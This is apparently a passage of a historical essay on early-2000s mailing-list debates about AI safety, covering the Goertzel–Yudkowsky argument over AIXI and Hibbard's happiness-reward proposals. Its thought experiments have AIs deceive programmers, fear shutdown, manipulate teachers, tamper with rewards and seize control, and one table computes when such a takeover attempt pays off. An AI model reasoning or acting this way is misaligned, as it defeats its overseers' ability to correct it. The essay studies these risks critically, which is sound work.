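- AIs would find one another more interesting than humans, as most humans find other humans more interesting than animals. Success among other AIs would become their driving goal.
- Computing resources are finite and AIs can copy themselves, so there would be some selection among them. In Goertzel's experiments with genetic algorithms, the starting point had mattered little. Populations ended up in whichever stable outcome could be reached from the widest range of starting points, and he guessed that indifference had a wider range than friendliness.

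Yudkowsky replied that evolution needs imperfect copying, and asked why a Friendly AI would copy itself at all, or let its offspring's goals change if it did. Goertzel answered with an imaginary AI, number 74, that thinks of a way to improve itself but can't predict all the consequences. It makes a modified clone to see what happens, rather than risk its own mind. Yudkowsky also suggested shaping the selection pressures so that the first AIs able to reproduce without help would want to keep their offspring Friendly. Goertzel strongly suspected that the first ones would, but doubted that the ninety-ninth generation still would. He thought friendliness to humans might by then be number 5,347 on an AI's list of priorities.

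The ban on basics seems to have helped here. The two men argued about whether a goal can survive repeated copying, which bears directly on design, and spent no time on whether AIs would hate people. The rule didn't exclude every sceptic. That same week someone on the list apologised for "throwing buckets of cold water over everyone" and told Goertzel that he was really talking about the end of the human race. Goertzel replied that the arrival of humans hadn't ended the other primates, and that what he valued most in humanity, such as love and creativity, could continue in other forms of life.

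The Friendly AI section grew into Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI*, which included an endorsement from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. The endorsement shows that Goertzel, who led an AGI project, took the safety argument seriously by 2001, but not that he changed Webmind because of it.

Other SL4 threads mixed the two subjects just as freely. In April 2001 a subscriber called Paul directed an Extropians reader to SL4's archive for discussions of how to create an open-source "seed AI", one that improves itself, and how the public would react to the Singularity. In October 2002 Goertzel posted a summary of a new book by Bill Hibbard, who argued in consecutive points that intelligent behaviour has to be learned and that human happiness should be the reward for learning it. James Rogers, a subscriber, attacked the first point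 and largely accepted the second. Hibbard wasn't a subscriber, so he asked Goertzel to forward his reply if the list rejected it. The reply reached the archive. Hibbard's later critique of SIAI started what *SIAI critique* calls a lively discussion on SL4.

### The questions of 1999

Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was losing patience with Extropians. In September 2000 he complained that he had been explaining himself for weeks and that nobody bothered to distinguish supergoals from subgoals. A supergoal is a goal an AI pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is one it pursues only as a means to another goal. An AI whose supergoal was helping people might protect itself only so it could keep helping them. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, told him that a leader has to learn to motivate people.

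Leitl was irritated too, and had said a few days earlier that he was sick of redundant posts about how wonderful the "sysop" would be. The sysop was to be a superintelligence that would run the world somewhat as an administrator runs a computer. Yudkowsky retorted that he had no duty to convince Leitl of anything.

Yudkowsky tried to deal with repetition by writing the answers down. When he circulated a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001, he asked readers to check its list of frequently asked questions before commenting. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Gordon Worley similarly advised newcomers to search the archives before taking further questions to Extropians or SL4. Worley's answers also show how easily a safety problem could come to look settled. He mentioned an AI that is told to love its creator and turns the universe into copies of that creator, but said any serious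 project could easily prevent such failures. He considered the current odds of disaster high, but expected the same research to bring the Singularity closer and make it safer.

By 17 February 2002 Yudkowsky was complaining on Extropians that people were asking the same questions as in 1999. He wrote that he could have understood progress in a direction other than Friendly AI, but there had been no progress at all. Leitl answered that Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's "baby", that most people outside their circle had never heard of it, and that he himself considered Friendliness a mythical property. Yudkowsky said he had at least expected people to find the concepts useful, whatever they believed about outcomes.

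SL4 may have made this worse by drawing the people who had absorbed those concepts to another list. But Yudkowsky made much the same complaint in 2000, when SL4 was only seven months old, and he was still explaining himself on Extropians in 2002. Leitl's answer explains more of the problem. He had followed the debate for years and remained unconvinced.

The harm done by excluding basics is harder to document, because people who decided not to post left no messages. Yudkowsky's account of an episode outside SL4 suggests what it could be. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky attended his talk on Friendly AI at a Foresight gathering in 2000 and, as Yudkowsky recalled, remarked that an AI asked to solve a famous problem about prime numbers might wipe everyone out to stop them interfering. AI safety researchers still use examples of this kind, but Yudkowsky thought it showed that Minsky hadn't got very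 far. He wrote Minsky off unless something new came up, partly out of impatience and partly because Minsky didn't seem interested in discussing the matter with anyone. Engineers who have only just started to worry about AI usually have basic worries, so a list that refuses to go over the basics suits them badly.

### Members' verdicts

On 13 March 2011 a subscriber proposed formally closing SL4, which he considered long defunct, and preserving its archive. The response was mixed and muted. He followed up with figures showing that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active, and posted the exchange there. The comparison shows how quiet SL4 had become, but it is a poor measure of how much discussion of AI had moved to LessWrong, which covered far more than AI.

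People who remembered the list disagreed about what had gone wrong. One had commented on the blog Overcoming Bias instead because SL4 required a subscription, and thought this requirement had put readers off. The man who wanted to close SL4 blamed too little moderation, a lack of links and, above all, repetition. He was especially frustrated by one prolific member who kept misunderstanding basic computer science. SL4 had a "sniper" as moderator and a rule against going over old ground, so these complaints suggest that Yudkowsky enforced the rules much less than he advertised them. If so, the rules probably turned away fewer people than their wording implies.

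Others had fonder memories. One listed three examples, all about safety or close to it: Rolf Nelson's proposal for deterring a hostile AI, Wei Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky, and Justin Corwin's reports on his AI-box experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. In a separate conversation, a LessWrong member who had read both forums judged SL4's discussions significantly worse than LessWrong's, with more poor messages and fewer good contributors. Another member thought LessWrong's voting system explained much of the difference.

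The subscriber who had proposed closing the list waited another month and then left. He reported that only spam had arrived since his last email.

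## The AIXI debate on the AGI list, 2003

On SL4, a newcomer's worry about AI could count as going over the basics. Goertzel's AGI list was more tolerant, and one message on it referred in passing to "serious AGI designers/builders on this list". In early 2003, subscribers discussed good and evil in machines at a fairly elementary level. Yudkowsky and Goertzel also had a much harder argument there about whether Goertzel was ready to build an AI more intelligent than a person. If list owners kept warnings away from engineers, this list should have lacked them, so these threads are the strongest evidence against that part of the delay claim.

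Yudkowsky used AIXI to make much of his case. AIXI is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent with unlimited computing power.

### Good and evil in January

On 9 January 2003 Philip Sutton, of the Australian organisation Green Innovations, responded to a passing remark by Goertzel about friendliness toward humans. Sutton wanted AGIs to be friendly to other forms of life as well. He thought a deep understanding of ecology probably required long, complicated mental simulations, which people were poor at running. The previous December, subscribers had discussed training AGIs on simulation games that copied parts of the natural world.

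C. David Noziglia replied that ethical behaviour was mostly an extension of self-interest. He thought a good grasp of game theory would make an AGI safer to live with than hard-wired instructions such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A subscriber who signed as Kevin was more worried. He warned that an AGI with a strong sense of self might come to fear being switched off and then try to block anything that could lead to that, however remotely. It might also argue convincingly that it was sentient when it wasn't.

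Ed Heflin thought suppressing an AGI's bad impulses would produce only a servile pet. He instead proposed a design, based on an idea of Goertzel's, in which one component would generate good patterns of behaviour and another evil ones, but neither could act until the two had combined into something useful. An evaluation function, perhaps modelled on civil and criminal law, would judge the results. Heflin conceded that the AGI could game any such function, and said people would eventually have to develop it inside a quarantined virtual world.

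None of this was very rigorous, and on SL4 Yudkowsky might well have sent some of it to the archives. But within a few messages the discussion had moved from a vague concern about friendliness to a proposed architecture, and the man who proposed it had also raised an objection to it.

### Goertzel's plan for teaching morality

Goertzel already had a position on the subject. In a March 2002 post to SL4, *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) said that Yudkowsky had asked him to describe the goals of Novamente, the AGI system Goertzel was building after Webmind. He had found that part of the system too hard to explain in isolation, so he posted a rough draft of a section on Friendly AI from the Novamente book instead.

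In an essay of the same year, Goertzel argued that an AI's values were more likely to survive repeated self-modification if they formed a suitable hierarchy. A subscriber who had read an article of his on the subject explained to the AGI list that, under Goertzel's plan, programmers would hard-wire the most general values where this wasn't too difficult, and the AI would learn the rest through training. Goertzel saw little use in hard-wiring very specific values, since an AI that reprogrammed itself was more likely to remove or distort them.

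### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter's model combines two older theories. Decision theory specifies what an agent should do if it knows how likely each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction covers an agent that doesn't know those probabilities. It treats every possible program as a guess about what is producing the data, and gives shorter programs more weight. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) sets out the combined theory. It was a technical report dated 17 January 2003, eight days after Sutton's message, and later appeared in the book that Legg had helped to name.

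*Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares AIXI to an idealised chess computer that plays perfectly by working through every possible combination of moves. AIXI does something similar without knowing the rules of the game in advance. At each step it takes the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

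where:

- $k$ is the present step and $m$ is the last step of the agent's life;
- $a$ is an action, $o$ an observation and $r$ a reward, which is just a number, each with its step written below it;
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program;
- $q$ is a program that stands for one possible environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits;
- each $\sum$ adds up the possibilities written under it, each $\max$ picks the best value over the action under it, and $\arg\max$ picks the action that gives the highest value.

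The rule is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum covers every program that, given AIXI's actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question, including those AIXI has already received. AIXI learns by dropping programs that get the past wrong. Each remaining program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so a 10-bit program (1/1,024) counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit program (about one millionth). AIXI then multiplies the total reward in each possible future by the combined weight of the programs that produce that future and adds up the results, assuming it will also act as well as possible at every later step.

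The rule contains no term for people or for what the reward is supposed to encourage. A teacher can reward AIXI for kindness, but AIXI still acts only to maximize its reward. If taking control of the teacher's button would bring more reward, the rule selects that action.

AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents: Alexei, who is separate from his environment, and Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as hers. It treats AIXI as a good model of Alexei. Any real machine would be part of its environment, as Emmy is.

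No computer can run AIXI, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and some of them never finish. Hutter therefore defined AIXItl, a version with limits on the programs' running time (t) and length (l). *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a page on Hutter's website, reproduces unsigned comments from the list about both versions. According to one, AIXItl does as well as any program within its length limit, apart from constant factors. These may be enormous, because AIXItl has to try all the other programs first. With a limit of only 100 bits, there are more than 10^30 programs. In another comment, the writer calls the work "great stuff", though subtly misleading about what it leaves out.

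The page suggests that Hutter knew what list members were saying about him, but he doesn't seem to have joined the debate, as no message from him has turned up in it.

### A game that AIXI would lose

Yudkowsky told the list that some problems people could easily solve for maximum reward were, as far as he could tell, impossible for AIXI even in principle. Goertzel answered that he didn't see this and didn't believe it. Yudkowsky promised a fair challenge that someone could physically set up, with success measured strictly by reward. He described this part of the dispute as "not a Friendliness-related issue".

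Shane Legg guessed that the challenge would involve Gödel's theorem. He suggested giving AIXI a series of mathematical statements, some of them unprovable, and rewarding it for correctly saying which were true. Yudkowsky said he had something quite different in mind, but defended AIXI against the suggestion anyway. Gödel showed that if a certain formal system is consistent, a particular statement is true but the system can't prove it. People don't know for certain that the system is consistent, but infer it from never having met a contradiction, and Yudkowsky argued that AIXItl could make the same inference. He expected it to do far better than people with similar limits at spotting such statements.

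Yudkowsky's own example was a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which AIXItl plays against a copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Yudkowsky argued that AIXItl would betray its copy because it wouldn't recognise that the two were bound to choose alike. A person playing against an exact duplicate could recognise this and cooperate.

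Wei Dai objected that game theorists don't generally accept this reasoning, which Yudkowsky called superrationality, after the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Yudkowsky replied that it followed from Dai's own definition of expected utility, which weights each possible state of the world by its probability given the action. If a copy always chooses as the player does, either both cooperate or both defect, and mutual cooperation is better. Under Yudkowsky's general principle, which he called the Golden Law, even a selfish agent should judge an action as though every sufficiently similar mind would take it too.

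A later commenter on LessWrong objected that Yudkowsky was judging minds by a few games that suited him, and that other games might reward other traits. Another replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma was hardly an obscure choice. The example exposes a limit of AIXI as a model of intelligence, but it doesn't show that a machine like AIXI would harm anyone. Yudkowsky also hoped it would convince Goertzel that he could find faults in AIXI that others missed, so that Goertzel would take his warnings about morality more seriously.

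### A failure that looks like success

Yudkowsky also summed up Goertzel's view of AI morality as he understood it. Programmers teach an AI morality by giving it the right feedback, and learn about AI morality themselves as they raise it. An informal theory is enough to start with, and the hardest problem is getting an AI to work at all. Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but said it missed how uncertain he was that an informal theory would lead to an AGI that was good for both humans and AGIs. He thought it might become clear as the work progressed that safety required a systematic theory.

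Yudkowsky objected that Goertzel was relying on experience to judge whether he needed a theory, when certain mistakes would make experience look reassuring until it was too late. In his example, a programmer believes that morality comes down to rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow only linearly. He builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation serves its interests. This is true while the AI depends on him for information and he can punish it, so the AI cooperates, and the programmer sees just what his theory predicts.

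In Yudkowsky's story, the AI eventually becomes intelligent enough to notice that the programmer is wrong. It could gain more by turning people into computing material than by trading with them, and its intelligence is growing much faster than he thinks. It also understands deception, because he had to explain it when teaching the AI why cooperation is worthwhile. It therefore offers him an attractive theory about the wealth that humans and AIs will create together, and says it can design a much better antibiotic if he lets it experiment with proteins. A year later, the solar system is computing material. Yudkowsky expected this to happen much faster in reality, but allowed a year because Goertzel disagreed with him about how fast an AI would improve.

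Simple arithmetic can produce such a reversal. As an illustration, suppose an agent earns 10 points by cooperating with its operators. If it instead tries to seize control of its reward, it has probability *p* of getting 100 points and otherwise gets nothing. The attempt is worth 100*p* points on average, so it is better than cooperating only when *p* is above 0.1.

| Chance of success, *p* | Average reward from an attempt | What the agent does |
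|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | Cooperates |
| 0.05 | 5 | Cooperates |
| 0.09 | 9 | Cooperates |
| 0.11 | 11 | Tries to seize control |

The agent has the same goal in every row. Its operators could test it at each of the first three stages and find nothing wrong, and they couldn't train the problem away by punishing bad behaviour, because there wouldn't be any.

Among other things, the example leaves out any penalty for failure. If the agent lost 50 points for a failed attempt, it would cooperate until *p* reached 0.4, so penalties could delay an attempt without changing the agent's goal. The example also gives the agent only one decision. With many decisions ahead, it might wait well past the threshold for a better chance.

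Goertzel's case gains most from dropping the assumption that the agent knows *p* exactly. An agent that put its chances at 0.15 when they were really 0.02 would try too early and fail 49 times out of 50. Its operators would then have a warning, and experiments would have taught them something important. This is more likely if the AI improves slowly, because it then spends longer being clever enough to try something but not clever enough to get away with it. The two men had disagreed since at least 2000 about how fast an AI would improve, which affects how much protection Goertzel's method could offer.

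Finally, AIXI by definition maximizes only reward, but this needn't be true of a system like Novamente, into which Goertzel meant to build some values directly.

### AIXI as a practice round

Yudkowsky complained that people with informal theories could dismiss any flaw he found. A builder can always answer that the finished system will have some feature that deals with the objection. When Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued on SL4 in December 2002, Hibbard told him he was overlooking temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. Nobody could defend AIXI by promising an extra feature, because Hutter had defined it completely.

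As a test, Yudkowsky therefore asked whether Goertzel would count it as a "practice loss" if he could show that Goertzel's strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out the human species, and that Goertzel hadn't noticed. Yudkowsky said he had suffered one himself and had changed his behaviour because of it. Goertzel could keep working on Novamente and would only have to accept that he wasn't yet ready to create an AI beyond human level.

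Goertzel's strategy would probably fail the test. If teachers reward AIXI for good answers to moral questions, it will learn to give them and continue until its surviving programs predict more reward from controlling the teachers or the reward signal. Hutter raised a similar possibility in his book on the theory. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get more reward, and that AIXI might tamper with its reward signal directly if it had no humans to manipulate. He thought AIXI would probably avoid tampering, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because doing so was unlikely to help it survive in the long term.

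Goertzel admitted that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI. He was typing at about 90 words a minute between more urgent tasks, and in half an hour he had to leave for a meeting about possible funding for Novamente, then finish a paper on gene networks. He hoped that in a couple of years he could spend 80% of his time on pure AGI work, up from 30%. He also said that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was a poor guide to what his whole team would notice about Novamente, which they understood far better.

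Yudkowsky replied that being too busy to discuss the danger was a sign that Goertzel wasn't ready. He suggested "I was feeling really tired that day" as one of the more likely epitaphs for the human species. He also argued that anyone who knew how to create a particular mental ability should be able to see at once whether AIXI had it, so someone who couldn't spot the deadly structure in AIXI didn't know how to create a safe structure in Novamente.

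That last step is doubtful, because an engineer might understand a working program thoroughly and still fail to recognise its equivalent in a sum over every possible program. Goertzel was also right that a result about AIXI wouldn't automatically apply to Novamente. But he had described a general method of learning about morality from experience, and one clear case in which experience misleads the teacher is enough to show that the method isn't safe for every design. He would then have to explain why Novamente was different.

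### Theory or experiment

Goertzel said he would have to understand AGI considerably better before he felt the need for a systematic theory of AGI morality, and he expected to gain that understanding only by experimenting with AGI systems. He also doubted that anyone yet knew enough to formulate such a theory, however desirable it might be. Legg was more optimistic about learning from mathematics. Goertzel thought mathematical theory would become very useful once it developed alongside practical work.

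He agreed that AI morality was a deep problem, praised Yudkowsky for demonstrating it, and said that the hidden failure could clearly happen. But he found no basis in Yudkowsky's writings for even a rough estimate of how likely it was, and he did not think they had shown that an AI had no significant chance of turning out well by accident.

Yudkowsky agreed that they hadn't. He based his conclusion on a large body of unpublished theory that would take a book to explain. He believed a good AI must contain some critical piece of information about human morality. Programmers could copy it from people or recreate human evolution with impossible precision, but the information was too long to arise by chance. He thought an AI that merely left people alive would be almost as hard to create.

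Since he couldn't explain all this in an email, he asked Goertzel to treat him like an expert in a distant field. Goertzel could check the conclusions that were easy to explain, such as the challenge to AIXI, and use them to decide how far to trust the rest. He granted that Goertzel would also have to allow for the possibility of being bamboozled.

This was a lot to ask of someone with a company to fund. Finding a flaw in how AIXI plays against a copy of itself is decent evidence of skill in decision theory, but much weaker evidence about the length of a moral code. On the central point, the obstacle was that Yudkowsky hadn't written up the missing theory for anyone, so Goertzel couldn't have found it by subscribing to SL4.

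Yudkowsky had come to this view only recently. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he later recalled realising that an AI could kill everyone, and a reader asking about the essay dated that realisation to late 2002. During the debate Yudkowsky said he had originally expected to find that AI development was hard to get badly wrong, which would have let him put his energy into ordinary AI work. A commenter on the essay still took a view close to Goertzel's, and thought it risky to insist on solving Friendliness before building an AGI.

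### After the debate

No moderator seems to have objected to the debate, and no message has turned up that called it off topic, sent it to SL4 or closed the thread. The list's owner was arguing at length himself, so other subscribers had little reason to think the topic unwelcome. Yudkowsky wasn't counting on persuading the owner. He wrote that if he could convince everyone except the builder whose theory was at fault, the bad publicity might push that builder to develop a proper theory just to prove him wrong. A public list full of engineers suited that purpose better than Yudkowsky's own list.

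There is no sign that Goertzel accepted a practice loss or changed his plans for Novamente. He kept working on the ethics of AI, and a year later he wrote about creating an AI that would respect the choices of others in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004). Legg went on to write a doctoral thesis that, according to Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), gave the theory its philosophical grounding. Yudkowsky reused the argument about hidden failure in May 2003, when he told Hibbard that Hibbard's design would appear to work only while the AI lacked the power to replace people.

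It is disputed whether Hutter changed his mind. About a decade later, Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to realise, after some discussion with people at SIAI, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. A LessWrong member who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this, and Hutter answered that he had never said so and that "these are mainly open questions". Yudkowsky replied that Hutter tended to talk himself back out of things. He remembered Hutter proposing a version of AIXI that cared only about the next few seconds, and so would stay in its box pressing its button. But he accepted that his memory might be wrong. Carl Shulman, whom he had named in support, had overheard a conversation with a different AIXI researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber. Another LessWrong member said he had put a similar argument to Hutter in 2002 and got no response. The archive can't settle the matter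 because it has no message from Hutter in the 2003 debate.

People still referred to the debate after the list had lost interest in it. Around 2011, a LessWrong reader who wanted to show a blogger what was wrong with AIXI couldn't find the critique that Yudkowsky had once planned to write. Other members pointed him to the AGI list's messages from 2003. He suggested that somebody should write the flaws down even if they now seemed obvious, and *The Problem with AIXI* later described them on LessWrong.

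## Bill Hibbard's critique, posted to both lists, 2003 to 2006

In May 2003, Hibbard posted his critique of SIAI to both SL4 and the AGI list, whereas Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued about AIXI on only one list. Hibbard later put a selection of the messages that followed on his website with their address lines intact, so readers can see which subscribers could have read each one.

Hibbard, whose book Goertzel had summarised on SL4 in 2002, worked at the Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison, Wisconsin. He was at least as worried as Yudkowsky, since he put the probability of unsafe AI close to 1 if nobody regulated it, but they disagreed about where the danger would come from.

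### Politics first

Hibbard (2003) opened *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* with a political objection. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be unworkable, and trusted the most advanced projects to attract the researchers best able to make an AI friendly. Hibbard thought this ignored who would own the machines. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing five billion dollars, and the owners to choose the AIs' values. A company would choose profit, and a government would choose political and military power. A well-meaning researcher who made the breakthrough would publish it, sell it or have it seized. Hibbard concluded that only a broad public movement, backed by an agency that monitored AI projects, could make the owners protect everyone else.

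His other three points concerned design:

- SIAI's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a wealthy owner could define them to suit itself.
- An AI could work out SIAI's definition of friendliness only after studying most of humanity, which would take a superintelligence. The guidelines didn't specify what values should steer its learning until then.
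- SIAI's theory of intelligence covered Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, but neglected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which behaviour brings reward. Hibbard considered reinforcement learning fundamental.

Yudkowsky answered on both lists about five hours later. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the real danger was that someone would do it by accident. A company that set out to build a profit-seeking superintelligence would fail to control it, he argued, so people fighting over an AI's values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He added that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it a fair one.

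He attributed six assumptions to Hibbard and rejected them all. One was that AIs would improve gradually throughout society, with no single AI leaping ahead. Another was that a government worker could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard replied that he had never called safe AI easy, and that people already expected government workers to regulate nuclear power stations.

Yudkowsky conceded a good deal on the design points. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete", found it alarming that he didn't have the full specification, and agreed that the theory would be unfinished until it said how to teach the AI. But he said no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them.

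That objection is fair when applied to a safety checklist but weaker against regulation in general, because an official who can't certify a design can still refuse to let anyone run it. Yudkowsky also told Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, since people who didn't understand intelligence might produce it on them by brute force. If so, there was a case for controlling access to large computers, even for people with a low opinion of Congress.

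### Values or thoughts

On 11 May Hibbard told Yudkowsky that SIAI was wrong to try to make AI safe by controlling its thoughts. He argued that an AI's learning and reasoning only had to be accurate, and that its safety depended on its values, meaning what it learned to seek or avoid. He proposed starting it with simple measures of human happiness and letting experience elaborate them, much as a baby first values its mother's warmth, milk and smiles and ends up loving her. He said its teachers should be well-adjusted people who had passed the kind of screening used for those in charge of major weapons.

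Durant Schoon, writing from an address at the film-effects company Industrial Light & Magic, defended Yudkowsky's approach by citing the threat of "Value Hackers". He argued that if programmers simply install an AI's values, somebody can corrupt them, but an AI that understands where its values came from can rebuild them. He added that a self-improving AI would eventually design its own successors and choose their values. He also asked why Hibbard's simple values should grow into the right complex ones. An AI that followed its instructions literally, he warned, might flood everyone with microscopic robots that kept their brain chemistry blissful.

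Hibbard answered Schoon on 16 May that values can be derived only from other values. He argued that an AI that asks whether its values are good must judge them by its base value, whether or not its designers have written that value down. He dismissed the bliss robots because drugs make people happy only briefly, as an intelligent AI would learn. He admitted that nobody could guarantee that values wouldn't drift over generations of AIs, but he expected that an AI that valued human happiness would have no motive to build one that didn't.

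Hibbard was right about base values. Schoon's AI needs some standard for reconstructing its values correctly, and "understanding" doesn't supply one. This shows that designers must choose a base value, but it gives no reason to think that a measure of happiness would be a safe choice.

### A draft law and its loophole

By late May the discussion had turned to regulation and was taking place only on SL4. Samantha Atkins argued that the public didn't deserve Hibbard's faith, saying that most Americans believed in demons and couldn't find Iraq on a map. Hibbard later wrote on his website that such contempt reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

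On 23 May Goertzel suggested that the main disagreement was over how fast AI would advance. If a radical insight let one AI improve itself very quickly, regulators would have no time to act, while a gradual approach would allow inspection and peer review. He expected something in between, which he didn't find very reassuring. Hibbard replied that machines with real intelligence were probably decades away and that the Singularity would come years or decades after that. He thought that regulating AI research at its current stage would do harm, and that regulation should wait until machines began to surprise people.

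Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds, which he said no previous supporter of regulation had managed to do. On 29 May Hibbard gave him a draft. It applied to any machine that learned and could perform at least *N* operations per second, with *N* perhaps 10^15. Such a machine had to have human happiness as its only initial source of reinforcement. A program trained by experts in human behaviour would measure that happiness from faces, voices and body language.

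He also set out how a government might enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Chips above a certain power would detect when someone had linked too many of them together on one problem, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Treaties would extend the system abroad. His law would have covered only machines at least 25 times as fast as the 2003 supercomputer he used as an illustration, which ran at 4 × 10^13 operations per second.

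Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half later. He didn't attack the enforcement plan so much as the value it would enforce. Hibbard supplied the design in the first three steps below, and Yudkowsky's objection begins at the fourth:

1. Experts label examples of happy and unhappy people, and a program learns to reproduce their labels.
2. Programmers make that program's score the reward of a much more powerful AI.
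3. The AI learns to act so as to get the highest score over the long term.
4. While the AI is weak, it can raise the score only by pleasing people, so the design appears to work.
5. Once it is strong enough, it can get a far higher score from quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. It replaces people with them.

The fourth step is the hidden failure Yudkowsky had described to Goertzel earlier that year. Yudkowsky added that a drug would also satisfy the measure, and that if he were inclined to propose regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design, which he called "invariably fatal".

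### What a better model can fix

Hibbard answered Yudkowsky the next morning, 30 May. He said the mannequins would tempt only a crude system that reacted to immediate rewards. He argued that an intelligent system would simulate the long-term effects of its actions, and that its model of the world would connect happiness with a loving family, shelter, freedom and meaningful work. He said that he himself lived by a simple value, the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

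The trouble is that two different parts of the system do the predicting and the scoring. In notation that neither man used, the AI picks the plan with the highest expected value of

$$H(x_1)+H(x_2)+\cdots+H(x_T)$$

where $x_t$ is what it will observe at time $t$, $H$ is the score that the trained program gives to that observation, and $T$ is the last moment it cares about. A better simulation gives better predictions of each $x_t$ but leaves $H$ alone.

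This is enough to deal with many drugs. If drugged people become miserable within a year, their faces will show it, $H$ will fall, and an AI that looks more than a year ahead will avoid the drug. But a mannequin never stops smiling, so if $H$ gives it a high score, a better simulation only makes the AI more certain that mannequins will produce a high $H$.

Hibbard's feelings about his wife don't resolve the problem either. He would refuse the doll because he cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, and he believed that learning would give any truly intelligent AI equally rich feelings. In December 2002 Yudkowsky had already told him why it might not. Yudkowsky argued that human altruism came from particular evolutionary pressures that an AI wouldn't share, so designers would have to transfer the moral machinery deliberately. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter.

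Hibbard made a better argument in the same message, pointing out that Yudkowsky's objection would work against any value defined by something a machine could measure. He said that SIAI had escaped it only by leaving its own supergoal vague. Yudkowsky had accepted three weeks earlier that a working theory must eventually be written entirely in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations it knows how to perform. He therefore needed the same kind of definition as Hibbard's but didn't have one.

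So Yudkowsky had shown that foresight doesn't protect people from a bad measure of happiness, but not that the design would always be fatal. Whether it would be depends on how the trained program would score objects unlike anything in its training.

### Smiley faces in 2006

SIAI replaced its guidelines with a theory called Collective Volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would collectively want and act on that. The document derided proposals like Hibbard's by imagining a universe tiled with little smiley faces. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) welcomed the removal of the undefined words. But he pointed out that the theory relied on its own system to recognise human screams, and asked how SIAI's AI could do this if nobody else's could recognise a human smile.

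Hibbard also supported his political argument with the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the government took over the project and threatened Davida with prison. He expected the government to do the same to SIAI if SIAI got anywhere near a true AI.

In June 2006 Yudkowsky asked for comments on a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, for a book that Bostrom was editing. It quoted a 2001 article in which Hibbard proposed having machines learn to recognise happiness, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their emotional values. The chapter asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". It also told the story of an army neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs that had learned to tell cloudy days from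 sunny ones instead.

Hibbard sent Yudkowsky three complaints. The first was that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. The second was that a superintelligence would recognise people better than people do, and a smiley face wouldn't fool it. The third was that he had published a newer design in 2004, with two learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, with humans' agreement as its reinforcement. The other would learn how to act, with that happiness as its reward.

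Yudkowsky said he had picked Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people and Hibbard's idea had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. He would have preferred to use AIXI, but it took too long to explain. He didn't think the new design made a relevant difference, because the AI was the code and so wouldn't read it and hand it back if the code was wrong.

On 7 June Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he now rejected hard-wired recognition, and listed six conditions for a fair test of his ideas. The AI had to recognise humans and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keep relearning how to do so. It had to count the dead as maximally unhappy, give unhappiness extra weight, and combine people's happiness by averaging, or by another method that gave it no reason simply to increase their number. It also had to model each person's long-term happiness and people's effects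 on one another.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on accurate recognition. Suppose ten billion people each score 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the AI can build a trillion mannequins.

| World | Total score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 6 billion | 0.60 |
| People, plus mannequins that score 0.01 | 16 billion | 0.02 |
| People, plus mannequins that score 0.9 | 906 billion | 0.90 |
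| Everyone dead at −1, plus mannequins that score 0.9 | 890 billion | 0.88 |

An AI that maximised the total score would build mannequins even if it barely mistook them for people. Maximising the average removes that incentive, but doesn't help when mannequins score higher than people. The penalty for deaths has little effect once mannequins outnumber the dead by a hundred to one. Only Hibbard's first condition excludes the mannequins, and it assumes the ability that Yudkowsky doubted an AI would acquire.

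### Telling apart and sorting

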